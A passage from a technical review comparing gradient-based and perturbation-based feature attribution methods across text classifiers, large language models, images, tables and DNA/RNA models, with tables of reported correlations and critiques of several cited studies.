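Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used a different baseline to explain a convolutional network that predicts five properties of a tumour from cancer pathology reports and declines to answer when it is too uncertain. They subtracted the centroid, the average embedding, from each word's embedding and took the dot product of the difference with the gradient. They explain that their embedding space is by default centred on the first word in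 the dictionary. Without the correction, each score would have compared a word with that arbitrary entry.

The main attraction of the gradient method was its speed. The reports can be up to 3,000 tokens long, and LIME's default of 5,000 perturbed copies gave explanations that changed from run to run. Dhaubhadel and colleagues needed about 50,000 copies per report for stable results. At that setting, 1,000 LIME explanations would take roughly 80 hours, compared with 50 minutes for the gradient method. The time saved let them explain about 13,000 reports and look for patterns in the classifier's errors, such as reports with words that pointed to two different cancer types.

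Dhaubhadel and colleagues say that the gradient explanations compared well with LIME's, but the evidence is limited. For reports of lung adenocarcinoma and breast ductal carcinoma, they counted how many times each method gave each word a positive or a negative score. Such counts can match even if the methods disagree about individual reports, and they don't test whether the methods rank the words within a report in the same order. The paper also reports no correlation coefficient and no comparison with uncentred embeddings, so the benefit of centring remains unmeasured.

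Centring makes sense if removing a word is like replacing it with an average one, as in the averaging classifier. But this network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so removing a word may have no effect, or a different phrase may then produce the strongest response. Dhaubhadel and colleagues also ran LIME in its position-by-position mode, which normally replaces removed words with a placeholder. If their software did this, subtracting the placeholder's embedding instead of the centroid would have given both methods the same baseline.

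## Do the scores agree in large language models?

The closest available measurement suggests only moderate agreement. In two language models, the rank correlation between a first-order gradient score and the effect of intervening on single tokens was about 0.4. Gradient scores are better at finding groups of tokens that sharply lower the output when removed together. First-order estimates can be very accurate for small components inside a model, such as single neurons.

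### What changes when the output is the next token

A classifier chooses among a few classes, but a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A user can explain one token's logit, its log-probability, the difference between two logits or the whole distribution, and the same word can score very differently on each. For example, a word that raises several logits equally can score high on each of them but zero on the difference between any two, as in a classifier with three or more classes.

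Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain model errors with such a difference, the logit of a wrong token minus that of a correct alternative. They accepted an alternative only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path. Although this target is clear, it is often unavailable, as they found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

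A common measure of change in the whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Jacobian Scopes* explains that the gradient of this divergence is always zero at the intact text because the divergence is at its minimum there. Gradient-times-input therefore gives every token a score of zero, while leave-one-out gives a positive score to any token whose removal changes the distribution.

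Removing tokens one at a time takes a lot of computation when prompts are long. The prompts that Tan, Zhang and colleagues took from GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents, averaged 12,374 tokens. Leave-one-out would need 12,375 forward passes for a prompt of that length. They used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that needs only one backward pass. In one test, *Jacobian Scopes* measured 0.027 seconds for a backward pass and 0.069 seconds for a forward pass. The backward pass was faster partly because the program computed gradients only for the inputs, not for the model's weights.

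The gap narrows if the user wants a separate explanation for every token of a long answer. One forward pass over the prompt and answer gives the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so leave-one-out needs no more passes than it would for a single token. Gradient-times-input needs a backward pass for each answer token. For a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer, leave-one-out takes 501 forward passes, while gradient-times-input takes one forward pass and 100 backward passes.

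### Single removals and joint removals

Researchers test token scores in two ways. They correlate the scores with the effects of removing tokens one at a time (leave-one-out), or they remove the top-ranked tokens together and measure the drop in the output. Only the first test measures agreement with leave-one-out, and a method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

The earlier example with two redundant words, $f=\min(1,x_1+x_2)+0.1\,x_3$ with all inputs at 1, shows the difference. Leave-one-out gives the words scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, which by definition correlate perfectly with the effects of removing single words. But removing its top word, $x_3$, along with either of the others lowers the output by only 0.1. Integrated gradients ranks the two redundant words first, and removing both lowers the output by 1.

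Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) come closest to the correlation test in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They used 2,000 texts and two models, GPT-J 6B and Llama-3.1 70B. They replaced the internal vectors of high-scoring tokens with vectors from a reference run and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and these drops.

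| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Token gradients (first-order) | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Attention rollout (combined attention weights) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Causal tracing (intervention-based) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |

For normally distributed scores, a Spearman coefficient of 0.41 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.28. That is well below the 0.5 to 0.6 estimated for recurrent classifiers, and near the top of the range for agreement between LIME and integrated gradients in DistilBERT. The 0.62 for causal tracing, which is itself based on interventions, may be a fairer benchmark than a perfect 1.

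The figure of 0.41 is an inexact measure of agreement between gradient-times-input and leave-one-out. The paper replaces internal vectors instead of zeroing a word's embedding, and it doesn't specify whether "token gradients" multiplies by the input. It also describes patching only each method's top-ranked tokens, so the correlation may not cover the whole text.

### HETA's curvature bound and correction

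Pramanik and colleagues explain the weakness of gradients with the second-order Taylor error, applied to a set of removed tokens. Let $\Delta$ be the combined change in the tokens' vectors and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability at some point between the masked and intact texts. The error of the gradient estimate is

$$\tfrac12\,\big|\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\big| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

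where $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest curvature in any direction. With one removed token, this is the leave-one-out error described earlier. Removing ten tokens with vectors of equal length makes $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ ten times as large and adds the interactions between them.

They also claim that the error is at least $\tfrac12\mu\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ if every eigenvalue of $H$ has a magnitude of at least $\mu$. This lower bound is false when some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, because their effects can cancel. For $f=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the bound gives an error of at least 0.5 when $x_1$ is removed, but the actual error is zero. Strong curvature therefore makes large errors possible but doesn't guarantee them.

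HETA's score for token $i$ is

$$a_i = M_i\left(\tfrac12 S_i+\tfrac12 I_i\right).$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows through attention from the token to the prediction, $S_i$ measures the size of the curvature at the token, and $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

HETA has no first-order term, and $S_i$ ignores both the sign of the curvature and the token's own vector. It therefore differs from gradient-times-input with a second-order correction, which would subtract $\tfrac12 x_i^\top H_i x_i$ from the gradient score, where $H_i$ is the part of $H$ for token $i$. In a linear model, $S_i$ would be zero for every token, even the most important one. HETA also masks each token to compute $I_i$, so some of its high correlation with interventions comes from how it is computed.

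In one test, HETA kept most of its advantage over integrated gradients when its curvature term was removed. Pramanik and colleagues inserted internal vectors from a text with the relevant evidence into a misleading one, then checked whether any of a method's top five tokens belonged to that evidence. Averaged over four models, HETA succeeded in 86% of cases, HETA without curvature in 77%, and integrated gradients in 52%. Curvature alone also had a larger faithfulness error than masking alone (0.254 against 0.179), but weighting the two equally reduced the error to 0.108.

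On a more standard test, which deletes tokens in order of their scores, the advantage was smaller. HETA scored 0.60 and integrated gradients 0.52.

Two inconsistencies make these results less reliable. One measure subtracts the share of attribution on an irrelevant passage from the share on relevant tokens, so it can't exceed 1 for HETA's non-negative scores, yet the reported values reach 5.10. The runtime Pramanik and colleagues report, less than half a second per text, also seems too short. Masking each of 512 tokens in a 6-billion-parameter model takes about $3\times10^{15}$ operations, or roughly ten seconds at the top speed of their A100 processor, and five if the program reuses results for earlier tokens. The correlation of 0.41 therefore needs independent replication.

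### Gradient scores on LAMBADA and IWSLT2017

*Jacobian Scopes* tests gradient scores by removing several tokens together. Let $y$ be the model's final hidden vector, from which it computes the logits, and let $v$ be a direction in the same space. The score of token $t$ is the length of the gradient of $v^\top y$ with respect to the token's embedding, with $v$ held fixed. The paper's three methods differ in their choice of $v$. Each needs only one backward pass, and none multiplies the gradient by the input.

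Semantic Scope sets $v$ so that $v^\top y$ is the target token's logit, which makes the score the length of the plain gradient. Temperature Scope sets $v$ to the direction of $y$, so its score measures how strongly a token affects the length of $y$. A longer $y$ makes the predicted distribution sharper.

Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole distribution most. This has a simple meaning when only two next tokens are plausible. If their probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, and their logits are $w_1^\top y$ and $w_2^\top y$, the matrix that measures the sensitivity of the distribution is

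$$F=p(1-p)\,(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top.$$

Its main direction is $w_1-w_2$, so Fisher Scope explains the difference between the two logits, without the user having to name the tokens.

The tests used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which requires clues from earlier sentences. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation of a German text. For each method, the researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the drops in the correct token's log-probability into one number. The table shows the magnitude of that number for LAMBADA first and IWSLT2017 second, so higher values mean larger drops.

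| Model | Random | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | Semantic | Fisher | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 / 0.30 | 1.28 / 1.04 | 1.19 / 1.04 | 1.30 / 1.06 | 1.32 / 1.08 | 1.32 / 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 / 0.25 | 1.72 / 1.35 | 1.71 / 1.36 | 1.68 / 1.24 | 1.77 / 1.38 | 1.86 / 1.38 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 / 0.41 | 1.56 / 1.36 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 1.64 / 1.30 | 1.67 / 1.39 | 1.66 / 1.29 |
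| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 / 0.19 | 1.12 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 1.16 / 0.78 | 1.17 / 0.80 | 1.17 / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 / 0.20 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.39 / 1.12 | 1.34 / 1.01 | 1.41 / 1.15 | 1.55 / 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 / 0.18 | 1.70 / 1.17 | 1.50 / 1.34 | 1.78 / 1.06 | 1.81 / 1.20 | 1.78 / 0.99 |

Fisher Scope beat gradient-times-input in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.11. Temperature Scope beat it in nine, with the largest gains on LAMBADA in the two Qwen models. The plain gradient won six and lost six, so multiplying by the input gave no consistent advantage. The study defined gradient-times-input as the unsigned length of the entry-by-entry product rather than its sum.

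*Jacobian Scopes* reports that its methods significantly beat the established ones in 10 of 12 settings. The comparison is between the best of three new methods and the best existing one, chosen on the same passages used for the test, which favours the new methods. The clear exception is translation with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients did best.

All the gradient methods far outperformed a random ranking when the test replaced tokens with zeros. When it used padding tokens instead, the differences were much smaller for Gemma-3 1B. On LAMBADA, every gradient method then scored 0.80 or 0.81, compared with 0.63 for a random ranking.

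The study has no leave-one-out ranking, so these results don't show how close gradients come to what single removals would achieve.

### Gradient-times-input and occlusion on seven prompts

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) tests gradient-times-input, occlusion, LIME and other methods on six models, from GPT-2 to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. One of its four measures, infidelity, is close to a direct test of the first-order approximation. It is the average squared difference, over random sets of removed tokens, between the actual change in the output and the change the scores predict.

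However, the study covers only seven prompts, and the paper shows the results in charts without giving the values. It also doesn't correlate gradient-times-input with occlusion, and similar infidelity scores for the two wouldn't show that they rank the same tokens highly.

The paper's own method removes a token by averaging over everything that could have stood in its place. Let $r$ be the model's response, $p$ the prompt and $p^{(i\to v)}$ the prompt with token $i$ replaced by $v$. The score is

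$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v P(v\mid\text{rest of the prompt})\,P\big(r\mid p^{(i\to v)}\big)}.$$

If the rest of the prompt makes a token almost certain, the sum nearly equals the numerator and the score is near zero. Zeroing the same token could still change the response greatly. Two removal methods can therefore disagree if one measures the information a token adds and the other measures the effect of leaving a gap in the text.

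### The same estimate inside the model

Perturbation also takes a lot of compute when researchers study a model's internal workings. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from another prompt, and record the change in the output. The prompts might be "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". Each component needs its own forward pass, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a 1,024-token prompt, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

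Attribution patching estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. If $n(x)$ is a component's activation on the original prompt $x$, $n(x')$ its activation on the other prompt and $L$ the output measure, the estimate is

$$\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

If $n(x')$ is zero, this is gradient-times-input with the opposite sign, since it measures the change in the output instead of the drop.

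Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the estimate misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. When only one token's attention score changes, its attention weight follows a sigmoid curve. If patching lowers the score from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.020. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. The correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

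The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the neuron looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate reflects the neuron's direct effect of 1.00. This method takes an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

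AtP* combines both corrections. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, even the uncorrected estimate found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives. One alternative patched random sets of components and compared the average output change between sets that included a given component and sets that didn't, much like LIME with equal weights. Researchers can check the highest estimates by patching those components individually, so false alarms matter less than missed components.

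In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the errors in models with up to 32 billion parameters. A few components often cause most of the total error. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of it.

The accuracy of the gradient estimates depends heavily on the task. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues measured the neurons with the largest estimates exactly, kept the gradient estimates for the rest, and counted how many exact measurements per layer it took to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect. In layers of up to 14,336 neurons, subject-verb agreement took 32 exact measurements, identifying which of two people received a drink took 2,416, and completing facts took 5,664.

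They also found that, on a single prompt, the errors of many neurons have the same sign. They measure a small representative sample, take the median error and add it to every unmeasured estimate. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. But adding one constant doesn't change the order of the unmeasured neurons or the correlation between their estimates and the true effects, so gradient estimates can have sizeable errors and still rank components well.

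A component's errors can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct the average effects of attention heads in two Qwen models. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion. But on the task of identifying who received something, it increased the error by 52% in one of the models, probably because the sample of measured errors wasn't representative.

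High accuracy for neurons doesn't imply high accuracy for words, because removing a word is a much larger change than patching one neuron. Kramár and colleagues cite their co-author Neel Nanda's suggestion that attribution patching may work less well for whole layers because larger changes have more non-linear effects, but they tested only smaller components.

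## Do the findings carry over to images, tables and DNA?

In images, tables and DNA, as in text, gradient and perturbation scores usually agree better on simple models than on complex ones. The details differ because each kind of data has its own features and ways of removing them. A gradient estimate is most likely to be accurate when removing a feature changes the input only a little, and it must use the same replacement for the missing feature as the perturbation score.

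| Data | Feature | How far a removal moves the input | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Word or token | The length of the word's vector | Usually a vector that no word has |
| Images | Pixel, patch or segment | Very little for a pixel, a lot for a patch | Black or mid-grey, depending on the scaling |
| Tables | Column | Depends on the column's units | A real value, such as no prior crimes, or the average if the columns are centred |
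| DNA and RNA | Letter at one position | The same for every substitution | No letter at all, which never occurs |

### Removing single pixels

Ancona and colleagues ran their removal test on images as well as film reviews. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also tested Inception V3, a much deeper network for classifying photographs. They removed random groups of pixels by setting them to zero.

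In some cases, such as the fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, gradient-times-input tracked single-pixel occlusion better than the other gradient methods did. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that is almost linear near zero. Ancona and colleagues infer that the gradient at the original image was close to its average as each pixel moved to zero, which is the condition for agreement with leave-one-out.

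On Inception V3, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting the sign of a pixel's effect, and their heatmaps were full of fine-grained noise. The first-order approximation should work best for small changes, such as altering one pixel of a photograph, but only if the gradient is stable over the change. Shattered gradients are a plausible cause of the poor results because Inception V3 is deep and has no residual connections, although the experiment didn't test for them.

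Zero didn't mean absence in any of these tests. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digits so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. If brightening a dark pixel in the hole of a "0" lowers the logit for "0" at a rate of 0.2, the pixel's gradient-times-input score is $(-1)\times(-0.2)=0.2$, so its darkness counts as evidence for the digit. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1 instead, the same pixel's value and score would both be zero. Kindermans and colleagues showed this effect by shifting pixel values, and it changes occlusion with zeros in the same way.

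Redundancy among pixels, like redundancy among words, can make the two kinds of explanation disagree. When a network with sigmoid units classified an image of a "0", integrated gradients gave high scores to the dark centre, while single-pixel occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order of each method's scores. Following occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following integrated gradients' order had the larger effect. They suggest that greying one central pixel makes little difference because the others are still dark, while greying several together lowers the network's score for "0".

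### Pixels and segments

LIME for images usually removes superpixels (segments of neighbouring pixels that look alike), while gradient-based methods score every pixel, so the two can highlight the same evidence at very different levels of detail.

Ross and colleagues tested this by adding a small grey square to a random corner of each MNIST digit image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. A network trained and tested on ordinary digits reached 96%, so the first network clearly relied on the square.

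In an example where the network mistook a 7 for a 3, both LIME and the plain gradient highlighted the square. The gradient also showed where adding or extending a line would change the prediction. LIME showed more clearly that the main body of the digit mattered, because it removed large pieces of the digit. Ross and colleagues judged the match by eye, and a cue this strong is easy to detect, so the test provides little evidence about whether the methods agree on weaker cues.

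A simpler test used images of five by five pixels, and either of two rules identified the class. One rule was that all four corners had the same colour. LIME and the gradient both highlighted the corners, and the network had in fact learned the corner rule.

Krishna and colleagues show how much the choice of feature can matter. On the image classifier ResNet-18, Spearman's correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored pixels. This isn't a fair comparison of perturbation and gradient methods, because an image has far fewer segments than pixels, and integrated gradients multiplies by the input while SmoothGrad doesn't. Krishna and colleagues didn't correlate gradient scores with perturbation scores on images.

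One could make that comparison by adding up the gradient-times-input scores of all the pixels in each segment. If the pixel scores had independent errors, summing 1,000 of them would multiply the typical error by only about 32, while a consistent signal would grow a thousandfold. But the sum would still leave out interactions between pixels, and the gradient would have to stay accurate while a whole segment was removed.

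### What should fill the gap?

Perturbation scores can disagree even with each other. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that detects floods in satellite radar images by labelling each pixel as water or background. They replaced one patch of the image at a time and measured the average drop in the probability of water across the rest of the area that the network had labelled as water.

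The patches were 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, in images 512 pixels wide. Larger patches got larger scores because they removed more of the image. They also mixed different kinds of evidence. For example, a large square over a narrow river gives the river and its banks a single score. Ancona and colleagues had seen a similar effect on a photograph, where occlusion highlighted the main subject only when the patches were large.

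The fill changed the scores even when the patch size stayed the same:

| What replaced the patch | Typical result |
|---|---|
| The lowest value in the image | Mostly positive scores for both water and background, usually higher for background |
| The average background value | Water counted for the prediction in some scenes and against it in others |
| A value drawn from nearby pixels, or a patch from another image | Similar to the average background value |
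| The patch's own pixels in random order | Highest scores along the water's edge |

The lowest value doesn't represent missing information well. Water returns a weak radar signal, so very dark pixels look like water, and filling a patch of land with this value adds evidence of a flood. In scenes with very large bodies of water, the water mostly scored positive with this fill but negative with the average background value.

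Schlegel and Hänsch also deleted patches in order of their scores and tracked how well the network still outlined the water. With the scores from the lowest-value fill, the outline stayed fairly accurate until they reached the water. In scenes with little water, they often reached it only after deleting 85% to 95% of the patches.

The study doesn't include gradient methods, but it shows that a gradient score can't match every version of occlusion at once. The gradient score for a particular fill uses that fill as its baseline. When a patch's pixels are shuffled, each position receives the patch's mean value on average, so the gradient score averaged over many shuffles equals the score for filling the patch with its mean. The two scores are equal even though only shuffling keeps the patch's mixture of bright and dark pixels.

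### Tables

A table has few features, and each usually has its own meaning. Replacing a feature with zero can still produce an odd input. For example, an age of zero describes a newborn. If the developer first subtracts each column's average, zero represents the average value, and gradient-times-input estimates the effect of setting one feature to its average.

Ross and colleagues joined 100 records of iris flowers to 100 records of breast tumours, so that either the four flower measurements or the 30 tumour measurements could predict the label. Their network's accuracy fell from an average of 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so they knew these measurements mattered. The plain gradient gave large values to the flower measurements, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even when Ross and colleagues varied how it perturbed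 the data.

LIME missed features that the network needed, but its choice wasn't necessarily wrong. The network was still 81% accurate without the flower measurements, so it must also use the tumour ones. Ross and colleagues suggest that this may be an extreme case for LIME, which works best when it can remove a small number of meaningful pieces. The plain gradient also has a weakness here, because it depends on the units of each column.

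Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on two tabular datasets. COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, and the model predicts whether a commercial tool scored them as high or low risk. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. On both datasets, the methods' disagreement over a neural network was similar to or stronger than their disagreement over logistic regression, which is linear before its final sigmoid.

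Based on these results, they suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity. The evidence is weak, because the methods should have agreed almost perfectly on a linear model if they had all explained the same quantity, so some of the disagreement must come from how the methods are defined. Gradient-times-input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, and the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, but the methods that multiply by the input disagreed strongly with those that don't. Han and colleagues found the same division on life-expectancy data.

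Disagreement was also stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that German Credit's larger number of features (20, against 7) may be why. Chance alone would produce some of this difference, because the expected rank agreement between two random rankings is 1/7 on COMPAS and 1/20 on German Credit. Chance also makes top-five overlap high on COMPAS, since any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three.

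Gradients are less needed to save computation on tables, since leave-one-out takes only 21 forward passes for a loan applicant with 20 features. Gradients are also useless for decision trees, which are common on such data, because a tree's output changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Krishna and colleagues could therefore compare only the perturbation methods on their tree-based models.

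### Changing every letter of a DNA sequence

DNA is the closest parallel to text, because a DNA sequence is also a string of discrete symbols. Its alphabet has only four letters, A, C, G and T. Biologists train networks to predict properties of a stretch of DNA, such as whether the proteins that switch genes on can reach it.

The standard perturbation method for DNA is in silico mutagenesis. It replaces each letter in the sequence with each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and records the change in the model's output. A sequence of $L$ letters therefore takes $3L$ forward passes, plus one for the original. *Basset* (2016), an early network for predicting DNA accessibility, summarises the results by giving each position two scores, the largest fall and the largest rise in output that any substitution there causes.

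Replacing one letter with another avoids having to define an absent letter, since every altered sequence could exist. Masking is another option for some models. *The DNA dialect* (2026), a review of language models trained on DNA, describes importance scores computed by masking a letter and checking the probability the model assigns to the original.

The network receives each letter as a one-hot vector with four entries. Changing letter $j$ at position $i$ to letter $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. To first order, the output changes by

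$$f(x_{i:\,j\to b})-f(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ib}}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}.$$

One gradient therefore gives estimates for all $3L$ substitutions. Suppose the sequence has an A at some position, with these gradients:

| | A (present) | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Estimated effect of changing A to this letter | 0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

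Gradient-times-input gives this A a score of 0.9, which estimates the effect of leaving the position blank. Subtracting the average gradient at the position, 0.2, gives a score of 0.7, which corresponds to mutagenesis. This equals the average of the four estimated effects with its sign reversed.

Centring matters because the four entries at a position always add up to 1. Adding five times their sum, minus five, to the model's output would therefore not change its prediction for any real sequence. But it would raise every gradient at that position by 5, and gradient-times-input would rise from 0.9 to 5.9. The estimated effects of substitutions and the centred score would stay the same. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (2026) applies this correction by subtracting the mean at each position from both its mutagenesis scores and its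 gradients.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, compared gradient estimates with the actual effects of substitutions in 9,158 DNA sequences that were not used to train their model. The convolutional model predicted accessibility in 81 cell types from sequences 251 letters long. Pearson's $r$ between the estimates and the actual effects averaged 0.70, with a median of 0.73. The estimates were consistently closer to the actual effects than uncentred gradients were.

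The gradient estimate was much faster than mutagenesis on long sequences, taking 0.75 seconds instead of 6,127 for ten sequences of 20,000 letters.

Sasse and colleagues argue that the gradient's error is acceptable because mutagenesis scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at only 0.58. This is reasonable for a biologist looking for patterns in real DNA, since the choice of training run adds more uncertainty than the gradient does. The argument doesn't help someone who wants to explain one particular model, because mutagenesis gives that model's actual responses and the gradient only approximates them.

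Agreement peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the training data, then fell to 0.71 after 11, when the model's predictions were most accurate. Agreement was also higher in models trained on only part of the data. Sasse and colleagues think the network first learns simple, roughly linear effects and later non-linear ones that the gradient misses.

The network's design had a smaller effect. Using ReLUs throughout lowered agreement to 0.61 without making the predictions worse. A shallower network had the same average agreement as the main model. One change to the training procedure raised agreement to 0.82 but made the predictions less accurate.

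### A harder case from RNA

Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, found that what a model has learned has a much larger effect. Their networks predict whether a cell would use an RNA molecule to make a protein. They trained one network to make only this prediction and another to predict the start of the protein as well. The second classified better, with an F1 of 0.961 compared with 0.911.

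Gradients approximated mutagenesis acceptably for the simpler network but poorly for the better one. Valencia and Hendrix tried the first-order estimate, integrated gradients and a new variant that averages gradients along only part of the path towards a sequence of one repeated letter. The most accurate method on the better network was still substantially less accurate than the least accurate method on the simpler one.

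Variation between training runs can't explain the poor gradient estimates for the better network. Its mutagenesis scores had a median correlation of 0.857 between runs, compared with 0.526 for the simpler network, yet they were harder to estimate from gradients.

The cause may be the rules that the better network had learned. That network reacted strongly to mutations that created an early stop codon, a group of three letters that ends a protein, while the simpler network hardly did. For example, a unit could detect the stop codon UGA by computing $\max(0,\,s-2.5)$, where $s$ is the number of matching letters. For UGG, two letters match, so both the output and the gradient are zero. Changing the last G to A raises the output to 0.5, but the gradient estimate of this change is zero.

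Such errors arise when the network's output changes nonlinearly between one letter and another, at inputs that are partly G and partly A, which never occur in training. As with the product of two words, interactions between letters don't cause these errors by themselves.

Averaging over many molecules hid much of the error. Valencia and Hendrix divided each molecule into regions and averaged the size of the effects in each region across molecules. For the better network, the resulting profiles from their new gradient method correlated with those from mutagenesis at 0.830 for protein-coding RNA and 0.969 for non-coding RNA. For the simpler network, both correlations were above 0.99. Gradients can therefore help find general patterns even when they are unreliable for a single sequence.

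*Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* (2025) also reports that the two kinds of method mostly found the same short DNA patterns. It compared mutagenesis, a perturbation method, with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that scores a network's internal features, and mutagenesis showed the patterns more clearly.

When a model predicts many values along a sequence, gradient methods also lose detail about where an effect occurs, because they must first combine the values into one number. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (2026) prefers perturbations for this reason.

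### Which text findings hold elsewhere?

The most consistent finding is that explanations agree more for simpler models, although the results on tabular data support this only weakly. The DNA experiments also show that agreement can change during training while the architecture stays fixed. The text studies discussed earlier didn't measure changes during training, so part of the difference in agreement between recurrent classifiers and DistilBERT could come from what the models had learned.

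Baselines need to match for every kind of data, but how much this matters varies. Changing the baseline made little difference to integrated gradients in the RoBERTa model that scores agency, but changing the fill could reverse the sign of the occlusion scores on radar images. Multiplying the gradient by the input is less general, because it suits removal by zeroing but not substitution.

The levels of agreement don't transfer from one kind of data to another. The 0.70 for DNA is a Pearson correlation for single substitutions in a convolutional network, while the tau of 0.11 for DistilBERT measures agreement between integrated gradients and LIME, which removes many words at once. A closer comparison would replace each word in a review with several alternatives and correlate the actual changes in the logit with the gradient estimates.

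## When the scores disagree, which one is wrong?

Often neither score is wrong, because the two methods measure different things. But if someone reads a gradient-times-input score as the effect of removing a word, the score is wrong when the actual effect is different. In BERT, gradient-times-input also often misses words that researchers planted to determine the prediction.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* from a film-review sentence that BERT classified. The token "eastwood" got the highest score from the length of the plain gradient, the lowest from gradient-times-input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer couldn't tell from these results whether the classifier relies on people's names. Part of the disagreement may arise because the gradient's length can't be negative, while the other scores can.

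### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

Nobody knows the true attribution for a real network, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. Jain and Wallace didn't treat gradients as the truth, but they expected a faithful explanation to correlate with other measures of importance. As Jukić and colleagues describe the reasoning, an explanation becomes more credible if several methods agree on it. Other researchers then used higher agreement as evidence of progress, for example when the conicity penalty made attention weights correlate better with integrated gradients.

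Neely and colleagues reject this practice. It assumes that a method gets better the more it correlates with some unobserved ideal, but no existing method has been shown to be a good proxy for that ideal. Under this assumption, the low correlations they found in DistilBERT would mean that at most one of their methods is close to the ideal. They also argue that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, it isn't clear which word is more important.

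Jukić and colleagues hold that a single trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision. If so, when two methods disagree, at least one of them must be unfaithful.

We can test these claims on a model simple enough to understand completely. In the earlier example with two redundant words and a minor third one, leave-one-out ranks the minor word first and Shapley values rank it last. Both rankings are correct, because removing the minor word lowers the output more than removing either redundant word alone, but each redundant word adds more on average when the words are added back in random order. Several rankings can therefore be faithful to the same model.

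However, Jukić and colleagues are right once we specify the question. If we ask how far the output falls when a particular word's vector is set to zero, there is only one correct answer, and gradient-times-input is wrong if it gives a different number.

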